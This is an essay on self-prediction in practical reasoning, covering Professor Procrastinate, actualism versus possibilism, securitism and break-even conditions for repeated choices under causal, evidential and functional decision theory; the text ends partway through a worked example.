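# Self-prediction and self-trust: when to act on what you expect yourself to do

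## Choosing now when the result depends on what one does later

The value of many choices depends on what the same person chooses later. A gym membership is worthwhile only if one goes to the gym, and enrolling in a course is worthwhile only if one studies. Someone facing such a choice can count on themselves to carry out the best plan, or can predict what they will actually do and choose on that basis. Economists, moral philosophers, psychologists and logicians have studied the problem, mostly in separate literatures.

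The standard example in ethics is Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book. If he accepts and writes the review, the result is worth 10, because he would see merits in the book that other reviewers would miss. If he declines, the editor finds someone less suitable, and the result is worth 6. If he accepts but never writes the review, none appears, and the result is worth 0. He could write it, since he has the skill and the time and nobody will stop him. But he knows his habits and expects that if he accepts, he won't write it.

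Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, introduced the example of the professor in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). In her version, the task is to comment on a graduate student's paper before a job talk, and the student ends up with a first-rate job offer, a second-rate one or none. The book review comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). Smith's version only ranks the outcomes, and the numbers 10, 6 and 0 keep her ranking while allowing arithmetic.

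### Three ways to choose

The decision can be drawn as a tree with two forks, and the professor can settle only the first today. The choice there is to accept or decline. Declining leads to an outcome worth 6. Accepting leads some weeks later to the second fork, where writing leads to an outcome worth 10 and not writing to one worth 0.

A naive chooser starts the plan that looks best without asking whether he will complete it. He accepts because accepting and then writing would give him 10, but he fails to write and gets 0.

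A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and chooses the best option now, given those predictions. He starts with the last choice in the decision tree. He will not write if he accepts, so accepting leads to 0. Declining leads to 6, so he declines.

A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out because he adopted it, even if reevaluating his options would lead him to choose something else. He accepts the review, writes it weeks later even though it looks like a chore by then, and gets 10.

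Resolute choice includes what a person does at the later choice as well as the first, so it is easy to claim too early. A professor who accepts today, tells himself he is resolute, and then does not write has chosen naively. Whether resolute choice is rational is a separate question. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued in different ways that it is.

The professor's story doesn't explain why he will fail. Often the reason is that a person's preferences shift between one choice and the next. Thoma gives an example in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). At the start of a coffee break, a viewer would most like to watch one episode of a television series, would next prefer to watch none, and would least like to watch two and lose the afternoon's work. After one episode, she prefers two to one and one to none. After the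 second, she returns to her original ranking. If she chooses naively, she starts the first episode meaning to stop after it, but watches both. If she chooses with sophistication, she foresees this, treats the real choice as one between none and two, and watches nothing. If she chooses resolutely, she watches one and goes back to work. Thoma points out that the sophisticated result is a bit odd, since the viewer prefers one episode to none throughout.

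A person may also be able to commit in advance to a later choice. Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, draws a decision tree in which the agent can guarantee the larger, later reward by accepting a loss at the outset. Suppose the professor can leave a deposit with a colleague, who returns it only when he finishes the review, and suppose this arrangement is certain to work. It is then worth 10 minus the nuisance it causes him, so it is better than declining if the nuisance is less than 4.

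Bermúdez links the word "sophisticated" closely to binding devices, whereas Thoma uses it for anyone who predicts their later choice and then picks the best act available. The broader use is more convenient because it lets us treat a binding device as one more option the professor has today, which he can compare with accepting without one and with declining.

### Where the subject comes from

Economists studied this problem first. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a person who picks the best plan for consuming a fixed stock of goods over time but remains free to reconsider it. He argued that this person generally will not keep to the plan, even if his circumstances and desires turn out just as he expected, because the weight he gives to a pleasure depends on how far off it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes.

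Strotz described two strategies for a person who recognises this about himself. He can precommit, by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz's examples include savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own habit of taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Or he can plan consistently, which means finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz found it less puzzling that people precommit than that they don't do it more often. His explanation was that people who are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities will give something up to keep open the options that precommitment would close.

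Bermúdez traces the sophisticated strategy to Strotz and the term "sophisticated" to a later paper, published in 1976 by the economist Peter Hammond. *Myopic Separability* describes the naive planner in this literature as someone who plans both present and future consumption on present preferences and ignores the chance that next period's preferences will differ. Economists still treat the topic as one of changing utility functions. Shefrin (2025) explains that they typically use that phrase to mean that people appear to change their minds over time, for instance by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again.

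Moral philosophers came to the question differently, through a puzzle about utilitarianism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda considered the principle that a person ought to do an act if and only if it brings about more good than any alternative. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do is open the window and shut the door. Then he ought to do both, and so, it seems, he ought to do each. But since each act is an alternative to the other, the principle implies that each is better than the other, which is impossible.

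Lars Bergström replied that two acts one can perform together are not alternatives to each other. Others proposed attaching a time to each act, but Harold Zellner showed in 1972 that this did not remove the difficulty. In his example, Tom would do best to drive to campus and teach his class, and second best to lend his car to a couple who want to go on a date. But if Tom drives to campus, he will skip the class, which is the worst outcome. Driving to campus is part of the best course of action open to him, yet lending the car would turn out better. Tom's problem has the same structure as the professor's. Philosophers later divided over it into actualists, who think that what a person ought to do now depends partly on what he would in fact do later, and possibilists, who think it does not.

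In more recent work from mathematical logic and computer science, the agents are idealised programs that have a description of their own code. Researchers ask what such a program can prove or predict about its own output, and whether it can rely on conclusions it will reach later by the same methods.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

What the professor will do later is a question of fact. His answer is a self-prediction, which is an evidence-based belief about what one will choose. The evidence might include his past invitations, the other work on his desk and how strict the editor is. The prediction is most useful as a number, called the follow-through probability: the probability that he will later do what his present plan requires.

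Ethicists usually stipulate what the professor would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they mostly discuss objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including those the agent does not know. Subjective obligations depend on the agent's beliefs or evidence. A person deciding what to do has only evidence to go on, so he has to replace the stipulated fact with a probability, which he may estimate badly.

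The professor can predict his conclusion accurately without knowing whether the reasoning behind it will be sound. Suppose he correctly predicts that in a month he will conclude that the book does not deserve his time. He may have read the book by then and found it poor, in which case the conclusion may be a good one, or he may be looking for an excuse.

The phrase "trusting oneself" obscures this point because it can mean relying on one's reasoning to be sound or relying on oneself to carry out a plan. A person can have either kind of trust without the other. The professor can be confident that the review is worth writing but have no confidence that he will write it. A stubborn colleague might be certain to finish whatever she starts but have good reason to doubt her judgement about what to start.

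His present choice can change what he will do later, reveal it, do both, or do neither. Saying yes to the editor might change it, because he has now made a promise, she will send reminders, and he would be embarrassed to let her down. Saying yes might also reveal something that was already true. If he accepts a fourth invitation while three reviews are overdue, he learns, or ought to learn, that he still says yes to everything, though accepting did not make him that way. A record of what followed past choices will often look the same in all these cases.

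People switch between these questions without noticing. Someone who thinks "I won't write it, so there can't be much reason to write it" is treating a prediction about what they will do as a judgment about how much reason they have to do it. Someone who thinks "People who accept usually deliver, so accepting will make me deliver" is treating a sign of delivering as a cause of it.

### Probability, expected value and two rules for choosing

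To use a self-prediction in his decision, the professor needs a conditional probability, in this case the probability that he will write the review given that he accepts the invitation. This is the probability that he both accepts and writes, divided by the probability that he accepts. If he accepted 10 of his last 20 invitations and wrote 2 of the reviews, the result is 2/20 divided by 10/20, or 0.2. Using 2/20 instead would mislead him, because it counts invitations he turned down. The 0.2 estimate is reliable only to the extent that this invitation resembles the earlier ones.

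To calculate an option's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With a follow-through probability of 0.2, accepting has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, compared with a certain 6 for declining. With a follow-through probability of 0.9, accepting has an expected value of 9. The two options have equal expected value when the probability is 0.6. According to Bermúdez, the usual theories of rational choice share the core idea that a rational decision maker picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, where utility measures how much the person values an outcome.

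That instruction leaves open which probabilities should go into the sum when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, given the evidence that the act provides. The two rules usually recommend the same act.

They disagree in the following version of the professor's problem. Suppose he has energetic spells that each last several months and together take up 30 per cent of his life. During a spell he writes every review he has accepted, and at other times he writes none. He cannot tell whether he is in a spell now, but he knows that spells make him more inclined to say yes and that 80 per cent of his past acceptances came during one.

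On the evidential rule, he should accept, because accepting is evidence that he will write. Given that he accepts, the probability that he is in a spell, and so will write, is 0.8. The expected value of accepting is therefore 8, which is more than 6.

On the causal rule, the good news is irrelevant because accepting does not cause a spell. Before he chooses, the probability that he is already in one is 0.3, so the expected value of accepting is 3, and he should decline.

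The disagreement depends on the direction of influence. If there were no spells, and promising the editor made him write 80 per cent of the time, both rules would use 0.8 in the sum and favour accepting.

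## How predicted failure changes what one should do now

### The follow-through threshold

Given the professor's payoffs, accepting and declining have equal expected value if the probability that he will write the review after accepting is 0.6. As a sophisticated chooser, he should accept only if the probability is higher. He may therefore do better to decline even if he thinks he is more likely than not to write the review.

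The same calculation works for any plan that one can start and then abandon. Let B be the value of completing the plan, S the value of not starting it, F the value of starting and failing, and p the follow-through probability. Starting has an expected value of pB + (1 − p)F, which is greater than S when

p > (S − F) / (B − F).

The top of the fraction is how much worse failing is than never starting, and the bottom is how much worse failing is than succeeding. The threshold changes a lot when the professor's circumstances change.

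| Circumstances | Accepts and writes | Declines | Accepts, doesn't write | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The journal would have to print a blank page | 10 | 6 | −10 | 0.8 |
| A missing review would cost the author her job | 10 | 6 | −90 | 0.96 |
| A nearly ideal reviewer is free | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hardly anyone else could review the book | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

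When the threshold is low, a person should sometimes start a plan that he expects to abandon. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White imagines a man called Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in, he will probably walk out again without confessing. Going in may still have the higher expected value, because confessing matters so much that B is far above both S and F in the formula, and a wasted visit would do him little harm.

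The professor can also change the probability. Suppose it is 0.5 if he simply accepts, so that he should decline. Suppose also that promising the author a draft by a certain date would raise it to 0.8, but would cause him worry equivalent to a loss of 1. Accepting and making the promise would then be worth 8 − 1 = 7, which is better than declining. He therefore needs a separate prediction for each thing he could do today.

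### Actualism and possibilism

The threshold rule treats the professor's later conduct as an uncertain fact, like whether the post will lose the book. Many moral philosophers object because his conduct is up to him. In the version of the case they debate, he could write the review but would not.

Actualists think the professor ought to decline, because they take account of what he would actually do. Possibilists think he ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over the rest of his life. That series includes accepting and writing, so he ought to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides can agree completely about what he is able to do. They disagree about which of those acts should count as options in working out his duty.

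Actualists argue first from consequences. If the professor accepts, the book gets no review, and if he declines, it gets an adequate one. He would take a co-author's unreliability into account, and it is hard to see why he should ignore his own. Cases about self-interest support the same conclusion. Christopher Woodard describes a woman, Smith, who is afraid of flying. She would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but if she bought the ticket, she would not board. Surely she should keep her money. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, similarly argues that someone who overeats should not keep junk food at home, even if he would gain more by keeping it for visiting friends and controlling himself. If possibilist reasoning is foolish in these cases, it needs a special defence in moral ones.

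The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats both areas the same way, because what matters in each is what a person can control. On his view, Smith ought to buy the ticket and board the plane. This makes possibilism consistent, but it doesn't make the advice to buy the ticket more attractive.

Possibilists start from the professor's freedom. He has a vice, but nothing compels him. A person can have a duty only to do what he can do, but, as Baker puts the possibilist's thought, "No one ever said ought implies is likely to." Possibilists also argue from logic. If the professor ought to accept and write, it seems to follow that he ought to accept. Anyone who denies this has to say that he ought to carry out the whole plan but ought not to take its first step.

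Jackson and Pargetter, who defend actualism, say exactly that. On their view, what someone ought to do depends on which set of options is being compared. The professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining today, but he ought to accept and write if they are the longer courses of action open to him. Although he can't do both, Jackson and Pargetter think incompatible prescriptions are objectionable only when they come from the same set. They add that he can still avoid all wrongdoing by accepting and writing, since it would then be false that he would fail after accepting, and he would have had no duty to decline.

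This is ingenious, but it gives the professor two instructions without ranking them. It also makes duties depend on how one groups the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who could, from best to worst, go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. If he did not gamble, he would kill. When one compares only gambling with not gambling, Jackson and Pargetter's view implies that he ought to gamble, although he could go to work. They can answer that he ought to go to work when one compares all three options, but they would still need to explain why the cruder comparison yields a duty at all.

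### Bad character as an excuse

Opponents of actualism complain that it lets people escape duties by being disposed to shirk them. Suppose a reliable colleague has the professor's skill and receives the same invitation. Actualists think she ought to accept, but on their view the professor escapes this duty only because he is unreliable. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Actualism and possibilism*, object that a disposition to do bad things should not get anyone out of doing good ones.

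The complaint has more force when the second-best act is bad. In *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, Timmerman and Swenson (2019) adapt Zimmerman's example of Tammy, who likes torturing animals and has just caught a stray cat. She could let it go and never torture anything again. But if she lets it go, she will choose to catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterward. Actualism implies Tammy ought to torture the cat for five minutes, although actualists agree she could leave it unharmed.

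Actualists can reply that ignoring what Tammy would do leads to ten minutes of torture. That explains why five minutes is better than ten, which nobody disputes, but not why she has a duty to torture the cat when she is free not to torture it at all.

Possibilism is hard to accept when failing to follow through would be disastrous. *Probabilism* (2023) describes a doctor, Stella, whose patient Bob needs two injections. Both injections would cure him (worth 10), neither would leave him ill (0), and the first without the second would kill him (−10,000). If Stella gave the first, she would freely choose not to give the second. Possibilism implies that she ought to give the first injection because it belongs to the best course open to her, even though Bob would die as a result.

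Possibilists usually answer that Stella has an unconditional duty to give both injections and a conditional duty to give neither if she is not going to give both. They can therefore say that something has gone badly wrong if she gives only one. But Stella has to choose now, and whether she gives both is still up to her. This conditional duty helps her decide only if she may treat her later choice as settled, which is what actualists wanted to allow.

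Possibilism can also excuse people too easily. In another of Timmerman and Swenson's cases, Larry will have $500 tomorrow, which he can give away to save three lives or spend on himself. He believes he will give it away only if he spends this evening reading essays by the philosopher Peter Singer, though he could give it away without reading them. Larry hates philosophy and loves video games, and his playing would also give his opponents a little pleasure. The best series of acts open to him is to play tonight and give tomorrow, so if his beliefs about his options are right, possibilism implies that he ought to play. Because possibilism gives no weight to predicted failure, it gives no weight to preventing that failure either. On the threshold rule, the evening's reading is valuable because it raises the follow-through probability.

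### Failures that a present intention would prevent

The professor might fail to write the review because his resolve will fade, whatever he decides today. Or he might fail because he would accept insincerely to get the editor off the phone, although he would write it if he sincerely decided to now. Simple actualism implies that he should decline in either case. That seems too generous to the insincere professor, who could solve the problem now by sincerely deciding to write the review.

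Securitism is the view that a predicted failure changes what one ought to do now only if no intention one could form now would prevent it. The insincere professor can secure the review by deciding to write it, so he ought to accept and write it. The professor whose resolve will fade ought to decline, because nothing he decides today would secure the review. Holly Smith worked out an early version in 1978, and Douglas Portmore developed the best-known one in 2011.

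Portmore adds a restriction on the state of mind that would secure the later act. Suppose that at 2 pm Doug can ensure that he eats a healthy meal at 6 pm, instead of pizza, only by irrationally believing that his life depends on it. Doug has no duty to hold that belief, so on Portmore's view he has no duty at 2 pm to eat the healthy meal at 6.

The securitist's idea also improves the threshold rule. Suppose the professor writes 30 per cent of the reviews he accepts casually but would write 70 per cent of those he put in his calendar. He can accept and put the review in his calendar today, which gives accepting an expected value of 7, so he shouldn't decline on the basis of the 30 per cent.

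But securitism still excuses bad dispositions that a person can't overcome immediately. In an example from Timmerman and Swenson, Gabi has $500 and wants a tablet computer. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she can use it to save three lives. No intention she could form today would make her do so, although tomorrow she would only have to decide to. Instead she buys the tablet today. Securitism implies that this is permissible, but that buying it tomorrow would be wrong. It is hard to believe that buying it a day earlier makes her selfish choice permissible.

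Jacob Ross raises a different problem about timing. In his example, kidnappers will corrupt Sally's character over the next five years through no fault of hers. The best future she can secure now is one in which she kills one person instead of two, but when the time comes she will be able to kill no one. Portmore's securitism implies that she now has a duty to kill exactly one person in five years, and that she will then have a duty to kill no one. Ross would judge each choice by what is up to her when she makes it. A securitist can answer that nothing Sally does today will secure a future in which she kills no one, and that she should plan around her future conduct as she would around someone else's. That seems right as a rule for what to do today, but it is much less plausible as a description of what she ought to do in five years.

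### Chances instead of facts

The views so far assume that there is a fact about what Stella would freely do after giving the first injection. Defenders of *probabilism* reject this assumption because they think a free choice must settle something that was not already settled. If it were already true that Stella would withhold the second injection, her choice would have nothing left to settle. They conclude that there are no truths about what people would freely do in future, only chances between 0 and 1, and that a person ought to take whichever immediately available free act has the highest expected value given those chances.

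Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Stella would give the second injection. The expected value of giving the first is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999. Giving neither is worth 0, so she ought to give neither.

Now suppose that Bob will die of his illness tomorrow unless he receives both injections, so giving neither is worth −9,999. Giving the first is still worth −8,999, so she now ought to give it. The probability that she follows through is 0.1 in both versions, but the probability needed to justify giving the first injection falls from about 0.999 to about 0.0001.

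This accounts well for how people's judgements change with the stakes. If we stipulate that Stella would fail, actualism implies that she should give neither injection in either version, and possibilism implies that she should give the first in both.

*Probabilism* requires that determinism is false and that the future does not yet exist. It also requires free acts to have objective chances, which some philosophers who agree that freedom is incompatible with determinism deny. Someone who only wants to make a decision doesn't need these metaphysical assumptions. She can instead use the probabilities her evidence supports, an approach White describes and attributes to Frank Jackson's later work. Those probabilities are useful even if there is already a fact about what she would do.

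Appealing to chances also fails to answer the objection that bad character can excuse someone from a duty. *Probabilism* answers it for cases where Stella is certain to withhold the second injection, arguing that she then cannot give both and has no duty to do what she cannot do. That argument does not apply when she has a 10 per cent chance of giving the second injection, because she can then give both. In the first version, she has no duty to start because she is unreliable, while a doctor with a 99.95 per cent chance of finishing would have to start.

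### Where White draws the line

White asks what role a person's predictions about her own free actions should play in her reasoning. He begins with a friend who comes into money and announces that he will probably gamble it away. The friend may be right, but he is speculating about conduct that is his to decide. But someone who knows that she usually says something cruel when she phones her mother might reasonably send an email on Mother's Day instead. White wants to explain why the email is responsible self-management while the gambler's prediction sounds like an evasion.

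Berislav Marušić argues that prediction is evasive whenever it replaces a decision. If how you speak to your mother is up to you, you should settle the matter by considering reasons for speaking kindly, and consulting your record treats it as if it were not up to you. White replies that the prediction shows only that you can't settle the matter before the call, because you may abandon any resolution you make. You can accept this and still believe that you will choose your words and be responsible for them. The prediction also concerns a later choice, so it avoids the separate puzzle of predicting a choice you are making now.

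White therefore allows self-prediction, but he thinks the expected-value rule allows too much of it. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. A man whose doctor has put him on a strict diet expects to give it up before it does any good, so he eats pizza at lunch. If their predictions are accurate, both men may be maximising expected value, but White thinks they are making excuses. Selfishness doesn't explain the fault, because Pierre's act would still be objectionable if he told the secret to cheer someone up, and the dieter's reasons all concern himself.

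White's test compares the best course of action, the second-best course and the failed attempt at the best. For the caller, these are phoning and being kind, sending an email, and phoning and being cruel. She can prefer the email to the cruel call because it spares her mother's feelings, but that is no reason to prefer it to a kind call. Pierre's best course is to keep the secret for good, his second-best is to tell it now for some benefit, and the failed attempt is to keep it for a while and then tell it for nothing. His reason for telling it now is popularity, which is also a reason not to keep it for good, but his duty to his friend already outweighed it.

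A person who predicts failure may therefore take the second-best course if and only if the reasons for it are enough to justify it, given the risk of failing. Reasons that would also favour it over the best course don't count. White calls these reasons "ideally-defeated", because the case for the best course would defeat them if the person could count on carrying it out. White calls the rule an anti-opportunism constraint, because it stops people from using their expected wrongdoing to gain something they would otherwise have to give up.

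The constraint can change the professor's threshold. Suppose that 4 of the 6 points for declining come from the substitute's review, and 2 come from a paid talk that he could give only if he declined. The substitute's review counts because it is a reason to prefer declining to accepting and failing, but not to writing a better review himself. The fee does not count because it favours declining over both. Under the expected-value rule, the remaining reasons make declining worth 4, which lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. A professor with a follow-through probability of 0.5 could decline under the original rule but not under this one. White does not offer such a formula, and he says that deciding when the remaining reasons are sufficient would take a full normative theory.

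The test works better for Gabi's case than for Tammy's. Gabi gains an extra day's use of the tablet by buying it today, but her enjoyment of it is also a reason to buy it instead of saving three people, so the constraint excludes that reason. Tammy's reason for torturing the cat now is that it will suffer less than it would later. That is no reason to torture the cat rather than leave it alone, so the constraint does not exclude that reason. Anyone who thinks Tammy must not torture the cat needs a further principle, perhaps a limit on what one may do even to prevent one's own worse acts.

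White concedes that his constraint would rule nothing out if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness. He finds single-value theories implausible, but the debate between actualists and possibilists developed among utilitarians, some of whom will not accept a solution that requires giving up their theory of value.

White is less sure about Patty, a smoker who is trying to quit. She keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because she will probably relapse and would then save about $10. Her thrift is consistent with quitting for good, so the anti-opportunism constraint does not rule it out, but keeping the packet makes relapse more likely. An expected-value calculation may be enough to show her mistake, since even a small increase in the chance of quitting could be worth more than $10. White is inclined to think that a person should also give priority to acts that support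 her effort, whatever the calculation shows, but he does not commit to a rule.

### Advice, decisions and blame

Some of the disagreement comes from using one "ought" for several purposes, including stating a person's duty and deciding what to advise him. Suppose the professor asks a friend whether to accept, and the friend knows that the professor won't write the review. The friend should probably tell him to decline. Actualists have taken this as evidence that the professor ought to decline. But giving advice is an act with its own consequences. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, adults should not tell him to turn right, even though he ought to turn right. So a possibilist can agree that the friend should recommend declining, because that advice doesn't settle what the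 professor's duty is.

The professor's own decision is different, because he can't give himself false advice and sincerely act on it. White's "ought" is the one that normally ends a person's deliberation, and to end his, the professor needs a single answer that takes account of what he expects to do. Timmerman and Cohen propose a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". In their example, Brandi could attend a friend's concert and be supportive, but if she went she would be cruel to the friend. On the hybrid view, she morally ought to go but practically ought to stay away. Following the practical "ought" minimises her wrongdoing given her faults, but she still does wrong by not doing what she morally ought to do. A possibilist who believes in conditional duties could reach much the same position.

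Actualism and possibilism both have awkward implications about blame. Timmerman and Swenson start from the plausible principle that people are blameless if they do what is permissible given their evidence, for the right reasons and none of the wrong ones. With actualism, this principle implies that Tammy is blameless if she tortures the cat for five minutes to avoid doing worse. Timmerman and Swenson suggest that actualists trace the blame back to earlier choices through which she became cruel. If she could not have helped becoming cruel, they are willing to accept that she is not to blame. With possibilism, the same principle implies that Larry is blameless for playing video games when he expects three people to die as a result.

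Timmerman and Swenson also show that an actualist about duty can use something close to a possibilist rule for blame. John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to attempt a rescue. If he had swum out, he would have remembered an appointment and freely turned back. He seems blameworthy for the child's death. In a second version, unseen sharks would have killed him on the way, and he seems blameworthy only for not trying. Timmerman and Swenson explain the difference by arguing that, without the sharks, John could have saved the child through a series of acts, and at each step his evidence would have required the next. His expected failure doesn't excuse him, even if it means that entering the water would have done no good.

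These distinctions remove most of the dispute about advice and much of the dispute about decisions. Actualists, hybridists and many possibilists can agree that Stella should not start the injections when failure would kill Bob and success is unlikely. They still disagree about whether she does wrong by not starting. An example that Baker takes from Michael Smith, and that originated with Gary Watson, makes it hard to say that she acts rightly and that any fault lies in her character. A player loses a tennis match and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands, although he is free not to hit him. He walks away. Baker adds a second player, just as angry, who controls himself and shakes hands. The first player's opponent can reasonably resent the snub, while the second player's opponent has nothing to resent. Since both players are equally angry, their anger alone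 can't explain the difference.

Baker thinks the conflict is built into ordinary morality. We believe that Bob has decisive reason to walk away, that decisive moral reasons justify what they favour, and that people can't justify a wrong by pointing out that they would otherwise freely commit a worse one. These beliefs can't all be true. Distinguishing the practical "ought" from the moral one means giving up the second belief. Baker accepts that step for someone who has made two incompatible promises and must break one, but not for Bob, who could meet all his obligations by shaking hands politely.

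## The argument from repeated decisions

The professor faces two different choices, first whether to accept the review and later whether to write it. But people often face much the same choice repeatedly. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) describes someone who enjoys wine with dinner and likes to work afterwards. A second glass spoils the work, so she prefers dinners with one glass to dinners with two. But when someone offers her the second glass, she briefly prefers to have two just this once.

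At that moment, she would most like to drink the second glass tonight and stop at one on every later evening. The repetition argument gives her a reason to doubt that this is how things will go:

1. The procedure by which she chooses tonight will run again at later dinners, where the choice will be similar.
2. When the choice is similar, the procedure tends to produce a similar output.
3. A person should judge a choice by everything she can expect to go with it, including her later choices.
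4. So she should judge tonight's choice by the results of the whole series of dinners.

Her "procedure" is whatever turns the situation into a choice, including her tastes, how she weighs reasons and the excuses she will accept. Because this procedure only tends to produce similar choices, she needs to know how closely her later choices correlate with tonight's before she can say how much of the series to count.

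### The break-even condition

Let c, the present sacrifice, be how much more she values the second glass tonight than the work it would spoil. Let n be the number of later dinners, and b the gain on each from refusing the second glass, as she sees it tonight. Let q be the probability that she refuses at a later dinner given that she refuses tonight, minus the same probability given that she drinks tonight.

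If she refuses 60 per cent of the time after refusing tonight, and 40 per cent of the time after drinking tonight, q is 0.2. Refusing tonight then goes with an average of 0.2 extra refusals per later dinner, each worth b. She should therefore refuse if

n × q × b > c.

Suppose c = 1, n = 9 and b = 0.8. The left side is then 7.2q, so she should refuse only if q exceeds 1/7.2, or about 0.139. If q is 0.2, refusing tonight loses 1 but brings an expected 1.44 later, so she should refuse. If the two probabilities were 60 and 50 per cent, q would be 0.1 and refusing would bring only 0.72, so she should drink.

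This simple version uses the same q for every later dinner. If the link weakens over time, she has to calculate q × b for each dinner and add up the results. Suppose tonight's choice shifts the probability of refusing by 0.5 at the next dinner, and the shift halves at each dinner after that. The nine shifts add up to just under 1, so the later gain is just under 0.8. She should drink, even though tonight's choice makes a large difference to tomorrow's.

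*Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (Ainslie, 2007) describes a game for lecture audiences in which successive players represent one person at successive times. Ainslie goes along the rows and asks each player to say "cooperate" or "defect". A player who cooperates earns everyone in the room a dime, herself included, and one who defects earns a dollar for herself alone. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played.

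Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, and each later cooperator brings her 10 cents, so she gains by cooperating only if n × q exceeds 9. If 19 people will play after her, q must exceed about 0.47. Ainslie says that a player has an incentive to give up the dollar only if she thinks doing so is necessary and sufficient to make later players do the same. Taking a dime is unlikely to reverse the trend if earlier players took dollars, but taking a dollar might end the trend if they mostly took dimes.

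The value of q therefore depends on what has happened so far. A diner who has refused the second glass for a month may lose more from one lapse than a diner who has drunk it for a month would gain from one refusal. Ainslie mentions an experiment with a similar asymmetry, in which false reports that a partner had defected disrupted cooperation more, and for longer, than false reports of cooperation disrupted defection.

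### Why predictability is not enough

Ainslie also discusses a thought experiment he calls Monterosso's problem. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whether or not she smokes this one. In another version, the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now. When Ainslie asks lecture audiences whether she has any incentive to turn the cigarette down, they emphatically say no in both versions.

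Her later behaviour is perfectly predictable in both versions, but q is zero because her choice now doesn't change the probability that she abstains later. That probability is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. A diner who will refuse at 95 per cent of later dinners, whatever she does tonight, also has a q of zero. A less predictable diner, who will refuse at 60 per cent of later dinners if she refuses tonight and 30 per cent if she drinks, has a q of 0.3 and should refuse.

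The repetition argument works only if what you expect to do later depends on what you choose now. The prediction "I always give in eventually" gives someone no reason to hold out tonight unless holding out would make her less likely to give in later.

Ainslie concludes that the smoker's present choice normally matters because it sets a precedent. But the angel's announcement removes every link between this cigarette and later ones, including the physical dependence on nicotine that smoking maintains. The audiences' answers therefore show that some link exists, but not that it is precedent. Smokers themselves may not know what the link is. Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to avoid tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes.

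### Three links between present and later choices

The most familiar link between decisions is causation. If the diner refuses tonight, she may start a habit, remember how well the evening's work went, or see the refusal as a precedent she does not want to break. *TDT for Humans*, an online essay about planning, models habits by supposing that each good choice makes the next one ten per cent easier. Getting to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first day, 90 on the second and 80 on the third, until it takes none. The essay says the exact figure doesn't matter, and one reader puts her own figure closer to one per cent.

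Choosing one way tonight can also make the opposite choice more likely later. A very unpleasant experience can make a person less likely to repeat what led to it, as another commenter on the essay points out. Or the diner may feel that refusing tonight has earned her two glasses tomorrow. In either case q could be negative, and the later dinners would then count in favour of drinking tonight.

Tonight's choice can also be evidence about her character. Suppose she has been losing interest in her work for months without noticing. Taking the second glass may be a sign of this, and her loss of interest will also affect later dinners, but the glass did not cause it. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, describes a well-known case with the same structure. Someone believes that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that smokers get it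 more often because one gene causes both the smoking and the cancer. Given these beliefs, she would see her own smoking as a sign of cancer but not a cause of it.

The remaining link is a shared procedure. Two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum because they carry out the same computation, even though neither affects the other. A person's choices on two evenings might agree for the same reason. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky built timeless decision theory around this idea. According to his one-sentence summary, quoted in *TDT for Humans*, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, wherever else that computation runs.

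Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, keeps this central idea. An agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results if every run of the procedure gave that output. The diner would consider the results of having a second glass at every dinner where she will use the same procedure. Her mood and conversation may differ from evening to evening, since only the part of her thinking that determines whether she has the glass needs to recur.

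### Which links count

Causal, evidential and functional theorists can all use the break-even condition, but they include different links in q.

| Link between tonight and later dinners | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's choice influences later ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tonight's choice reveals a trait that affects later ones | No | Yes | No |
| The same procedure produces all the choices | No | Yes | Yes |

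Suppose that, according to the diner's records, she refuses a drink at 60 per cent of later dinners after refusing one, and at 25 per cent after drinking. The difference, 0.35, is the total q. For simplicity, suppose that 0.10 of this comes from causation, 0.15 from evidence about her character and 0.10 from a shared procedure.

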